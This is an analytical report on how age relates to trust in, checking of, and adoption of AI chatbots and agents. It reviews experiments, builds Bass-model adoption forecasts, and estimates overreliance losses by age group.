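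The age gap was widest in the last 40 trials, which suggests that older adults learned more slowly. If they had started out too trusting but learned at the same rate as younger adults, the gap should have narrowed. Their slower adjustment to the alarms in Sanchez's simulation also fits this explanation. But older adults also did worse in the standard game, which has no faces, so the result may reflect differences in learning from wins and losses more than differences in trust.

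### Rating an AI system's answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues tested 1,485 US adults aged 18 to 77 for *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026). Participants clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about cooking, careers, travel, health disorders and medication to what appeared to be an AI system. The answers were scripted and, to the researchers' knowledge, all accurate. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer and, at the end, the system's overall trustworthiness.

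The table shows each generation's odds of giving a higher rating, relative to the average of the four generations.

| | Gen Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Gen X (43–57) | Baby Boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.64 | No clear difference | 1.24 | No clear difference |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Gen Z gave the lowest ratings on both questions. Ratings of accuracy peaked among Millennials, and Boomers' ratings were almost as low as Gen Z's. Verasight's 2026 survey had a similar peak at ages 30 to 49.

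Because every answer was right, the study measured average trust but not calibration. Gen Z's ratings were too low for these answers, but the same scepticism might be useful with a chatbot that makes mistakes. Without wrong answers, the study could not show whether Gen Z participants were better at spotting errors or doubted everything more. Judging by the age limits of the generations, Cohn and colleagues collected the data in about 2023, when chatbots were newer and less accurate, so Gen Z's opinions may have changed since.

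In one part of the experiment, some participants heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud as well as seeing them on screen, and they rated the answers as slightly more accurate. A voice is no evidence that an answer is right, so well-calibrated trust would not have changed. The effect did not vary with age, so it does not support the idea that older people are more easily swayed by a human-sounding machine.

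Boomers saw the system as more human-like than Gen Z did, but did not find its answers much more accurate. Older participants also agreed, on average, with slightly more of four statements: that the system was honest, knowledgeable, unbiased and acting in the user's interest. Cohn and colleagues urge caution about that result because answers to the four statements were only loosely related, so they may not measure a single attitude.

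Participants also indicated whether they would check each answer with another source. Age made no overall difference, but its effect depended on the topic. Older people were more likely to check answers about medication and health, and less likely to check those about cooking, travel and careers. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a 67-year-old's odds of being more inclined to check an answer were about 2.4 times a 22-year-old's for medication and half a 22-year-old's for cooking, if both thought the answer equally accurate and equally risky.

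People of all ages were more inclined to check answers about health and medication, so older adults differed mainly in distinguishing more sharply between topics. Cohn and colleagues suggest that many older adults have a health disorder or take several medicines, so a wrong answer is more dangerous for them. In the decision rule, higher stakes (L) make checking worth more effort. But people were only stating what they intended to do, and their intentions show attention to the stakes rather than to whether an answer is right.

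A model based on generation fitted the ratings of trustworthiness and accuracy better than one based on age. Cohn and colleagues consider such results consistent with the theory that each generation's shared experiences shape its attitudes. But their age model allowed only a straight line, while the generation model used four averages, which can follow a curve. Accuracy ratings rose and then fell with age, so a straight line was bound to fit them badly. The better fit for generation therefore shows that the relationship is curved, but it doesn't show a cohort effect, because each generation in a single survey is also an age group.

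Treating the generations as ordered from youngest to oldest gave exactly the same fit as leaving them unordered, because the two are the same model in different notation. The ordered version therefore does not help separate age from cohort either.

### Changing people's minds

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's arguments could make people reverse a decision. At Kobe University in Japan, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 judged two moral dilemmas: whether to switch a runaway trolley onto another track, killing one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Participants then read aloud a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view and judged again.

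| Reversed their judgement | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = .08), but the study was too small to settle the question. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.5 or higher, and the observed ratios were about 2.1 and 1.4. Older adults did move significantly further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma.

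Neither dilemma has a correct answer, so changing one's mind is neither overreliance nor good calibration. Some of the reversals may not have been due to the AI. Anyone who moved from 3 to 4 on the scale counted as having reversed, and some people would do that if they answered the same question twice. Without a group that saw no counterargument, there is no way to tell how many reversals happened this way.

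Attitudes to AI again predicted behaviour poorly. The two age groups did not differ significantly in their general trust in AI, and that trust did not predict who reversed their first judgement. Confidence does not explain the age difference either. People who were less sure of that judgement were more likely to reverse it in the switch dilemma, but older adults were surer than younger adults.

In the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to reverse their judgments. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these people may have used the AI's argument to avoid the effort of thinking through a hard question. If so, poor health or tiredness might increase reliance on AI at any age. However, lower scores were not linked to reversals in the switch dilemma or among younger adults.

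Unfamiliarity with chatbots is another possible explanation, since 84% of the younger adults had used one, compared with 12% of the older adults. Prior use did not predict reversals, but there were only nine older users and nine younger non-users, too few to separate the effects of experience and age.

The same design could measure calibration if the questions had known answers and the AI sometimes argued for a wrong answer. Well-calibrated participants would change their minds more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

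### Why the results conflict

The studies vary in what they can show about calibration.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Does it measure calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Whether a device worked | Ratings | Yes, for ratings |
| *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* | Whether a car worked | Ratings | Yes, for ratings |
| Sanchez | Type and timing of errors | Behaviour and ratings | Yes, at one level of overall reliability |
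| Bailey and Leon | Cues to trustworthiness | Trust in general | Indirectly |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice and wording | Ratings and intention to check | No, average trust only |
| Tamura and colleagues | Which side the AI argued for | Change of judgement | No, persuasion only |

Some of the conflict between findings arises because studies use "trust" for several different outcomes. In the research that Cohn and colleagues review, younger people were more willing to trust chatbots with their personal data, while older people trusted a virtual clinician more. These results are compatible, because trusting a chatbot to keep data safe is different from trusting its medical advice. Higher trust ratings are also compatible with more frequent checking, as Sanchez's older participants showed.

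The difficulty of the task matters too. Sanchez cites an experiment that made few demands on participants and found no age difference in trust. Older adults doing two things at once may gain more from automation that works, and so rate it more highly. They might not rate a system highly if it helps with something they can easily do alone.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that Gen Z's ratings may be low because young adults have seen more of AI's mistakes. If so, older adults who use chatbots every day should be about as sceptical as young adults. The researchers could not test this because they had not asked participants how much experience they had with AI.

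Comparing only young and old adults can hide a pattern in middle age. The experiments with machines and AI arguments compared groups averaging 19 to 28 with groups averaging about 70 to 74, and left out most people in between. In the accuracy ratings that Cohn and colleagues collected, the odds of giving a higher rating were 80% greater for Millennials than for Gen Z, but only about 5% greater for Boomers. Comparing only Gen Z and Boomers would have shown almost no difference. If calibration also peaks or dips in middle adulthood, experiments that recruit only students and retired people will miss it.

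## Forecasting the adoption of AI agents

National adoption is a sum over age groups. If each group makes up a share w of the adult population, and a share a of the group uses the technology, then

national use = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + w₃·a₃ + …

The weights are the easy part. U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) gives the US population by age in July 2025. Its age bands differ from those in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but if people are evenly spread within each band, about 20.4% of adults are aged 18 to 29, 33.1% are 30 to 49, 22.6% are 50 to 64 and 24.0% are 65 or over. With Pew's 2026 rates of chatbot use, the sum is

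0.204 × 66 + 0.331 × 61 + 0.226 × 42 + 0.240 × 23 ≈ 49%,

which is the national figure Pew reported. The same weights with the 2024 rates give 33%, also Pew's figure. The weights change slowly, so nearly all the uncertainty over the next few years comes from the adoption rates.

### The diffusion curve

Adoption of a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the product runs out of new users. The standard equation for the curve comes from a 1969 paper by Frank Bass. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the many models built on it. For a group with ceiling m, the share that will ever adopt, it is

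da/dt = (m − a)(p + q·a/m).

The left side is how fast use grows. On the right, m − a is the share of people who will adopt but haven't yet, and the second bracket is the yearly rate at which they adopt. Part of that rate, p, reflects influences other than existing users, such as advertising and news. (This p is unrelated to the calendar-time effect labeled p earlier.) The other part grows as more people adopt, and q sets how strongly people respond to others' adoption.

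With p at 0.01 and q at 0.45, people who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 1% a year at the start and 23.5% a year once half of the eventual users have adopted. The number of new users per year peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is a little over eight years with these values.

The basic equation assumes that nobody who starts using an agent stops. Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which a constant fraction μ of users stops each year. If p is negligible, use then levels off at m(1 − μ/q) instead of at the ceiling m. With q at 0.5, a group that loses 10% of its users a year settles at 80% of its ceiling, while one that loses 20% settles at 60%. Two age groups that were equally ready to try an agent could therefore end up with very different levels of use.

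The Bass model's main weakness is that its parameters are hard to estimate early on, when forecasts are most useful. Both curves in this table set p to zero and pass exactly through Pew's national figures for 2024 and 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60%, q = 0.65 | 33% | 49% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Ceiling of 95%, q = 0.35 | 33% | 49% | 57% | 65% | 77% |

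A poll of 1,000 adults in 2027 could barely tell the two apart, yet by 2030 they differ by 18 points.

Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, forecast adoption without assuming a known ceiling. They start with a range of plausible values for p, q and m, taken from similar products or expert judgement. As sales figures arrive, they give more weight to the values that fit them. They then simulate many possible paths, adding random departures from the curve that are largest when adoption is fastest. The forecast is a spread of outcomes that narrows over time.

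It is hard to choose comparable products for forecasting the adoption of AI agents. Researchers have fitted the Bass model to televisions, dishwashers and CT scanners, all of which people had to buy and install. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few formal models of how AI spreads, and cites a study of one US higher-education institution in which AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. Chatbots are probably a better starting point than these earlier products, at least for agents that people use through the same apps.

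### Age groups that influence one another

Age groups can differ in where they start, how fast they adopt and where they stop. They also affect one another, since a retired person may hear about an agent from a grandchild. Fibich, Golan and Schochet (2022), in *Compartmental limit of discrete Bass models on networks*, extend the Bass model to any number of groups with such influences. In their model everyone adopts eventually. With a separate ceiling for each group, the equation for one group becomes

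da/dt = (m − a)(p + q·x),

where x is the level of use that its members see around them, a weighted average of use in their own group and in others.

The table applies this in yearly steps to two groups, using invented values. Adults under 50 start at 10% with a ceiling of 70% and p at 0.02, while those aged 50 and over start at 2% with a ceiling of 50% and p at 0.01. q is 0.8 for both. The younger group responds only to its own use. In one case the older group does the same, and in the other it gives use among the younger group 30% of the weight.

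| Share using an agent | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10% | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| 50 and over, responding only to their own age group | 2% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 50 and over, responding partly to the young | 2% | 4% | 12% | 25% |

Contact with younger users nearly doubles older people's use by year five and raises national use from 35% to 40%, even though older people's own willingness has not changed. Ordinary surveys do not measure how much weight people give to each age group, so two forecasters with the same polling data could reasonably choose different values.

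A single national curve that uses average values of p and q tends to overestimate how fast people adopt. Suppose there are equal numbers of young and old people, and each year 30% of the young and 10% of the old who have not yet adopted do so. After five years, 83% of the young and 41% of the old have adopted, or 62% overall. Applying the average rate of 20% to everyone would give 67%. This is too high because the young adopt sooner, so the people who have not yet adopted are increasingly old and adopt at the lower rate.

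Fibich and colleagues prove that this holds when everyone responds to the same overall level of use and groups differ only in p, only in q, or in both, with the groups higher in p also higher in q. The result can reverse if one group adopts unprompted and another only copies it. Families in which the young try agents and then set them up for their parents would be closer to that exception.

### How much generational replacement adds

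If the age gap in chatbot use were purely a cohort effect and nobody changed their habits, national use could rise only as young adults, most of whom use chatbots, replaced older people, who mostly do not.

Census Bureau figures give an estimate of how quickly younger cohorts replace older ones in the adult population. In July 2025 the United States had 72.0 million people under 18, so about 4.0 million turn 18 each year. In 2020 it had 84.0 million people aged 45 to 64, which means that about 4.2 million turned 65 each year, or 22 million over the five and a quarter years to July 2025. The population aged 65 and over grew by only 9.0 million in that time, so the other 13 million or so must have died, at a rate of 2.5 million a year.

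If new adults use chatbots at the rate of the under-30s (66%), they are 17 points above the national rate of 49%. People who die, at the rate of the oldest group (23%), are 26 points below it. Among 270 million adults, national use rises each year by

(4.0 × 17 + 2.5 × 26) ÷ 270 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

The estimate leaves out migration and deaths before age 65, but neither could change it much. It would be 0.6 points if as many adults died each year as turned 18, and 1.0 points if every new 18-year-old used a chatbot.

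Pew's national figure for chatbot use rose by about 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Cohort replacement, in which young people reach adulthood as older people die, can explain about one of those points. Apart from any effect of Pew's change of wording, the rest came from people who were adults throughout the period and started using chatbots.

At the other extreme, the gap could be purely an age effect, with each age group's rate fixed. National use would then fall as the population ages. Applying Pew's 2026 rates to the age mixes of 2020 and 2025 gives a decline of about a tenth of a percentage point a year. For a forecast two or three years ahead, how fast each group's use changes therefore matters far more than whether the gap reflects age or cohort.

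Generational replacement matters more over decades. Half a percentage point a year adds up to about 15 points in 30 years, enough to determine whether an agent becomes nearly universal. Replacement also matters once use stops growing within each age group. If use levelled off at 90%, 85%, 70% and 40% in the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, national use would be 72%. If the gap between the groups were a cohort effect, replacement would then add about 0.6 points a year, which would be the only growth left.

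Cohort replacement could still matter for technologies that spread very slowly. According to the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, the average passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, so new equipment takes a long time to reach most cars. Even so, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2023), which analyses insurance data, predicted that automatic emergency braking would spread from 23% of registered vehicles in 2022 to 47% in 2027. That is nearly 5 percentage points a year, about ten times the rate of cohort replacement in the chatbot example.

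### From stated willingness to expected use

A new kind of agent may have no usage data to fit a curve to, only polls of willingness. A forecaster can multiply the share of people who say they are willing by the ratio of use to willingness for a technology where both are known. For robotaxis, the riding rates from Batur and Pendyala imply that 47 people had ridden for every 100 who were willing in the younger group, compared with 8 in the older group. The combined figure would be 35 if the groups were the same size.

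The table applies these ratios to YouGov's survey with Visa on letting AI make purchases. Gen Z and Millennials are the younger group, and Baby Boomers are the older group.

| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to let AI buy | 48% | 33% | 41% |
| Expected use with one discount for all | 17% | 11% | 14% |
| Expected use with a discount for each age | 23% | 3% | 13% |

The single discount gives almost the same total but about four times as many older users. A company forecasting its revenue might never notice the mistake. But a company planning telephone support for older customers would hire far too many people, and an estimate of how much older people could lose through agents' errors would be about four times too high.

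Robotaxis are an imperfect guide to shopping agents, partly because they run in only a few cities, while an AI agent works anywhere with an internet connection. The forecaster should therefore remove the part of the discount due to location. If willing younger people were 1.4 times as likely as willing older people to be in a city with robotaxis, as in the earlier illustration, the older group's ratio would rise from 8 to 12 per 100 and its expected use from 3% to 4%.

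The discount also shrinks as a technology spreads. Many people who are willing to ride in a robotaxi but have not yet done so will ride in one when the service reaches their city, so the ratio reflects both how far the technology has spread and how seriously people meant their answers. One way to separate the two is to treat stated willingness as a rough guide to the ceiling m and use the diffusion curve to estimate the timing.

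A discount used to convert stated willingness into expected use applies only to the survey question it was estimated from. The share who said yes differed threefold between YouGov's two polls on AI purchases, so a discount estimated from one wording would make a forecast based on the other three times too high or too low. The best evidence would come from asking people of each age what they would delegate and checking a year later what the same people had delegated.

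### Levels of delegation, spending and assets

A forecast of AI agent adoption depends on what counts as using an agent, because many more people take advice from AI than let it act. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that over 40% of online adults who have used generative AI have asked it for advice or recommendations, while only a minority of consumers delegate tasks to agents. One reason is that consumers have had access to few agents capable of complex tasks.

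*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) models adoption in three phases: people try a chatbot, then get help from an assistant inside the software they already use, and finally delegate to an agent that plans and acts. A forecaster can estimate the share who move from each phase to the next. This example starts with Pew's figures for chatbot use and applies invented rates to the later steps. Among people aged 30 to 49, 30% of assistant users go on to an agent that asks for approval, and 40% of those let it act within limits. The corresponding rates for the older group are 20% and 25%.

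| Share of all adults in the age group | 30–49 | 65+ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI assistant | 61% | 23% | 2.7 |
| Use an agent that asks for approval | 18% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Let an agent act within limits | 7% | 1% | 6.4 |

Moderate age differences at each level compound into a large one, so applying the age gap for chatbots to independent agents would greatly overstate older people's use of the agents in this example.

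The chain assumes that people start with an assistant and then move up to an agent. Langrené and colleagues describe models of successive product generations in which the newer product attracts both users of the older one and people who never had it. Agents could also attract both groups. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still let an agent in a supermarket's app handle the weekly grocery order.

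The forecast also depends on whether it counts people or money, as with robo-advisors. To forecast the share of spending that belongs to agent users, the forecaster multiplies each group's weight by its average spending per person, s:

share of spending = Σ w·s·a ÷ Σ w·s.

Suppose 15%, 18%, 8% and 3% of the four age groups use agents, so that 11.5% of all adults do. If online spending per person is in the ratio 2:4:3:2, agent users account for 12.7% of online spending, because the group that uses agents most also spends most. If average assets are $10,000, $100,000, $300,000 and $400,000, agent users hold only 7.3% of assets. Estimating how much money passes through agents also requires the share of spending or assets that users in each group let agents handle.

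### How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers have been forecasting the adoption of driverless cars for longer than that of AI agents, and at least one forecast took age into account. Bansal and Kockelman, in *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, surveyed 2,167 Americans in June 2015 about the cars they owned, the cars they planned to buy and what they would pay for each kind of automation. They then simulated the respondents' decisions year by year up to 2045.

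In the simulation, age affected adoption through the chance of buying a car. Each extra year of age lowered the odds that a household would buy a vehicle, rather than do nothing, by about 4%, so the odds at 65 were about a fifth of those at 25, other things being equal. When a household bought a new car, the simulation added full automation if the household's stated willingness to pay exceeded the price of the automation.

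Bansal and Kockelman ran eight scenarios with different assumptions about prices, willingness to pay and regulation. The table compares the full range of their results with later estimates.

| Share of vehicles with the technology | Range of the eight scenarios | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full self-driving, 2025 | 5.2–19.4% | Close to zero |
| Automatic emergency braking, 2025 | 15.6–41.5% | About 37% |
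| Lane centring, 2030 | 19.7–51.2% | 24% expected in 2029, combined with adaptive cruise control |

The braking estimate is a linear interpolation between the Highway Loss Data Institute's figures for 2022 and 2027. The lane-centring estimate is a later projection by the institute, reported by the National Safety Council.

All eight scenarios overestimated the adoption of self-driving because they assumed that people could buy it. The simulation priced full automation at $40,000 in 2015, falling by 5% or 10% a year. But in mid-2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), vehicles needing little or no attention from a driver still generally operated only as specific services in selected cities in four states. Better modelling of age could not have corrected this error. The simulation also assumed that people would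 pay what they said they would. In the survey, 59% of people would pay nothing for full automation, but 7% said they would pay $26,000 or more, and if the price fell by 5% a year, it would be below $26,000 by 2025.

Supply decisions also help explain the other two rows. Carmakers had voluntarily agreed to put emergency braking in nearly all new vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022, and its spread is near the top of the forecast range. Lane centring is heading for the lower part of its range. The two systems also differ in price and appeal, but the comparison suggests that manufacturers' decisions can matter more than what buyers of any age say they want.

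Bansal and Kockelman collected other forecasts from the same period, which mostly extrapolated from older vehicle technologies or relied on expert opinion. These forecasts varied widely. One was that self-driving cars would make up about 30% of all vehicles by 2040, and another was that they would account for 90% of US trips by 2030. About 7% of adults had ever ridden in one by early 2026, so the second forecast has almost no chance of coming true.

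### Forecasts for 2030

Published forecasts of agent adoption differ. Bain, a management consultancy, estimates that US "agentic commerce" could reach $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, or 15% to 25% of online retail. Gartner's *Marketing Predictions for 2026* expects less than 10% of e-commerce revenue to come from consumer shopping tools built on generative AI by then, because of limited adoption. Bain's figures imply a total online market of about $2 trillion. In a market that size, Gartner's forecast would amount to less than $200 billion.

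Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions. Bain counts purchases that an agent initiates, influences or completes, including through a retailer's own agent, but excludes journeys that use AI only for search or discovery. Gartner counts revenue that originates in the shopping tools. If an agent narrows a choice to three washing machines and the customer then buys one in the usual way, Bain would count the sale even though the customer took advice without delegating anything.

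Bain's range looks high on present evidence for purchases that agents complete. With the age-specific discounts above, 23% of younger adults and 3% of older ones would use a buying agent. If they gave it a quarter of their online spending, agents would handle about 6% of the younger group's purchases and under 1% of the older group's. Those discounts came from a technology at an early stage, and adoption could be much wider by 2030. But even if half of all adults used buying agents, they would need to give agents 30% of their online spending to reach the bottom of Bain's range, assuming that users and non-users spend the same amount.

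Deloitte predicted that in 2026 more people would use generative AI inside existing applications than through standalone tools, and that daily use of generative AI within search would be four times as common as daily use of any standalone tool. Pew's February survey found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results and 49% used chatbots. This supports the direction of Deloitte's forecast, though Pew asked whether people ever did each thing.

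The age gap is also narrower for AI summaries, which appear without anyone asking for them, than for chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 38% read the summaries, compared with 72% of those under 30. This gap is 34 percentage points, compared with 43 for chatbots, and it is also smaller in log-odds (1.4 compared with 1.9). Some older people may read the summaries without recognising them as AI, since 14% were not sure whether they read them.

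### Defaults, employers, relatives and shocks

When a company switches on an agent by default for all its customers, the share of people with an active agent can jump at once, rather than rising gradually as the Bass equation describes. It becomes the share who own the product, minus those who turn the agent off. Suppose 80% of younger adults and 60% of older adults own a phone that gets the agent in an update, and 30% of the younger owners and 10% of the older ones turn it off. The agent is then active for 56% of younger adults and 54% of older ones, even if younger adults would have been far more likely to install it themselves. People with an active agent may not give it any tasks, so the forecast still needs a rate of use for each age group.

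Employers also change the age pattern by giving agents to their workers. If half of all workers get one, the employment rates assumed earlier imply that 33%, 40%, 35% and 10% of people in the four age groups would have an agent through work, again with a peak in middle adulthood. A forecaster can add these people to each group's starting level and then assume that some of them will start using agents at home too.

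Adoption is harder to measure by age when people use agents on behalf of relatives. If a 45-year-old woman uses an agent to pay her 75-year-old father's bills, company records show a user aged 45, although the money at risk is his. He might truthfully say in a survey that he has never used an AI agent. Forecasts of spending or assets should count such money under its owner's age, so survey researchers would need to ask whether people use agents on someone else's behalf.

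A shock, such as a widely reported fraud carried out through agents, can delay adoption, shifting the curve to the right. In the two-group example with contact between ages, a one-year pause in new adoption would leave use in year five at 44% instead of 54% among the young, and at 18% instead of 25% among the old. Both groups would catch up later. If the shock convinces some people never to delegate, it permanently lowers the ceiling on adoption.

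A shock can affect some age groups more than others, as the Uber crash did. Bansal and Kockelman warned that a well-publicised catastrophe could set adoption of driverless cars back by years, but none of their eight scenarios included one. *Toward a new AI winter?* argues that the spread of a technology through networks can itself lead to irregular booms and busts. A forecaster who cannot predict the date of a shock can still include one in a random year of some simulated paths, with a separate effect for each age group. This gives a wider and more realistic range than smooth curves would.

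## Estimating the risk of overreliance

An adoption forecast supplies the first term in an estimate of what people of different ages may lose by relying on AI when it is wrong. The expected yearly loss per person in an age group is

d × n × e × u × L.

Here d is the share of the group who delegate, n is the number of tasks each of them delegates in a year, e is the share of tasks the AI gets wrong, u is the chance that an error goes uncaught, and L is the average loss from an uncaught error.

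Figures by age for AI agents are scarce, so this example uses daily chatbot use from Pew Research Center, which was 31% among adults under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 and over. Most of these people are taking advice rather than delegating, but the formula works for any answer they act on. Suppose each daily user relies on AI for 100 tasks a year and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. If people under 30 miss one error in five and lose $50 each time, their expected loss per head is

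0.31 × 100 × 0.05 × 0.20 × $50 = $15.50 a year.

With the same inputs, the older group loses $3.50 per person. The two groups would face equal risk if u × L were 31 ÷ 7, or about 4.4, times as large in the older group. This would be true, for example, if older users missed 40% of errors and lost about $111 on each missed error.

The break-even ratio depends on which kind of use matters.

| Pew measure | Under 30 | 65+ | Break-even ratio |
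|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 21% | 4% | 5.3 |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 7% | 4.4 |
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 23% | 2.9 |
| Get medical advice from chatbots | 27% | 11% | 2.5 |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 38% | 1.9 |

For medical advice, older people would face the same risk per person as the young if they were only two and a half times as exposed on each error. Because of sampling error, with 1,000 people in each age group, the true ratio for daily use could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 5.7.

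Underreliance also has a cost per person, which is the share of the group who would gain by delegating but don't, multiplied by the number of tasks and the net value of delegating each one. Suppose 30% of older adults and 10% of younger adults pass up a gain of $1 a task on 100 tasks a year. Underreliance then costs $30 per older adult and $10 per younger adult, compared with $3.50 and $15.50 for overreliance. If these invented figures were right, a campaign that scared older adults away from AI would do them more harm than good.

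### Per head, per user and per task

The ranking of age groups can change depending on the unit used to measure risk. In this table, the younger group's inputs stay at their original values, while the older group's inputs vary from row to row.

| | Per task | Per user | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | $0.50 | $50 | $15.50 |
| 65+, same inputs | $0.50 | $50 | $3.50 |
| 65+, losing $100 per uncaught error | $1.00 | $100 | $7.00 |
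| 65+, losing $120 and missing 40% of errors | $2.40 | $240 | $16.80 |
| 65+, losing $120, missing 40%, with 50 tasks a year | $2.40 | $120 | $8.40 |

In the last row, an older user faces more than twice the yearly risk of a younger user, but the risk per head is about half as high in the older group because so few older people are users. A family deciding whether a grandmother should use an agent needs the figure per user. Deciding when an agent should stop and ask requires the figure per task. A government agency dividing a budget between age groups needs the risk per head multiplied by the size of each group. Because the US has more people over 65 than adults under 30, total losses in the two groups would be equal at a ratio of about 3.8 instead of 4.4.

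The formula also multiplies averages, so it underestimates a group's true loss if the people who delegate most also check least.

### How often the AI is wrong

Published error rates apply only to the questions tested. For an experiment on checking in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) wanted difficult questions, and planned to use ones that both tools had answered badly in a public comparison of AI search tools. Newer models got most of those questions right. Yazan and colleagues kept one, asking which investment firm had supposedly committed $5 billion to India, and wrote five others for which online sources conflict or only partly fit. Chatbots got the India question wrong more often than not. The error rate from the original questions would have been out of date, while the new set would have given a rate far too high for everyday use.

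The 5% error rate in the example is therefore an assumption, but it doesn't affect the break-even ratio as long as both age groups face the same rate. The rates may differ. For example, if older people ask about drug interactions and younger people ask for recipes, the AI could be wrong twice as often for the older group, which would lower the break-even ratio from 4.4 to 2.2.

### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers, rather than relying on self-reports. They gave 199 adults aged 19 to 78 six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

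Whether participants checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference. Many participants therefore checked correct answers or accepted wrong ones without checking.

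Yazan and colleagues left age out of their models, partly because older participants knew slightly less about chatbots (a correlation of −0.20). When the chatbot was wrong, one standard deviation more of this knowledge raised the odds of choosing the right answer by about 50%. If age mattered only through this knowledge, a person one standard deviation older than average would have odds about 8% lower, far too little to produce a fourfold difference in risk.

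The experiment may understate overreliance. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and every answer had a search button beside it. To keep out careless respondents, Yazan and colleagues also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which may have excluded some of the most overreliant participants.

Missing information is harder to notice than a false statement. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who saw AI advice often left out important details that the AI had omitted, even when offered a bonus for the best response. Those who worked without advice wrote less detailed responses but were more likely to include the key information. The researchers do not split this result by age.

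Evidence from work is weaker because it comes from workers' own reports. In the July survey by Epoch AI, US workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%. An output may have gone unedited because nobody read it or because somebody read it closely and found it correct. These figures aren't broken down by age either.

The clearest age difference is in what people intend to check. Older adults are more inclined to verify answers about medication and less inclined to verify answers about cooking. If they act on those intentions, their u is lowest where L is highest, so using separate averages for u and L would overstate their risk.

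### Who spots mistakes and fakes

Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being young for catching AI errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that computer engineering students caught errors most often in coding and technical topics and tended to miss subtle errors in reasoning. It also cites a study in which medical trainees were only 55% accurate at judging whether AI output contained errors, and 44.2% accurate in complex clinical cases. A retired nurse might do better than either group on a question about medicines.

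Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 59% of those under 30 and 36% of those aged 65 and over say they at least sometimes come across news they think is inaccurate, according to a Pew survey described by the blog Media Confidential (2025). This could mean that younger people are better at spotting errors. But they may also see more errors because they ask more questions, and some of the news they doubt may be true.

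Researchers have measured the detection of synthetic media more carefully. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses data from people who tried to tell AI portraits from photographs. It uses d′, a measure of sensitivity that is zero for someone guessing. No age group leaned towards answering "real" or "fake", so d′ converts roughly into the share of pictures a group misjudged.

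| | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Pictures misjudged, approximately | 12% | 13% | 19% | 27% | 33% |

People in their sixties made about 2.7 times as many mistakes as those in their twenties. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which probably describes the same experiment, found that accuracy fell more steeply with age on phones than on computers. Confidence and exposure to AI accounted for part of the decline, but a substantial age difference remained.

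Even young adults can be poor at telling fake faces from real ones. In a laboratory study, *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed 80 faces to 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89, who rated how real each face looked while lying in a brain scanner. Both groups rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older group. Washburn and colleagues had removed fakes with obvious flaws and replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so participants had few clues. Each face stayed on screen for three seconds, and participants then had three seconds to respond, which may have made the task harder for older people.

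The age pattern also varies by medium. Washburn and colleagues cite a review of video studies that found no consistent link between age and detection, although some studies included few older people. Cohn and colleagues describe a German-language study of people aged 18 to 64 in which older participants were worse at recognising AI-generated audio, but age made no significant difference for images or text. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, older people were more likely to mistake AI-enhanced dental pictures for real ones, as were people of any age who trusted AI's answers more.

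Spotting a fake face and noticing that an agent has booked the wrong month are different skills, and age might affect them differently. In the scanner study, the older group scored higher than the younger one on accumulated knowledge (116 against 108) but much lower on reasoning about new problems (95 against 116). Older users may therefore catch errors that contradict what they know but miss those that require them to compare unfamiliar details. No result here directly estimates u by age for AI agents.

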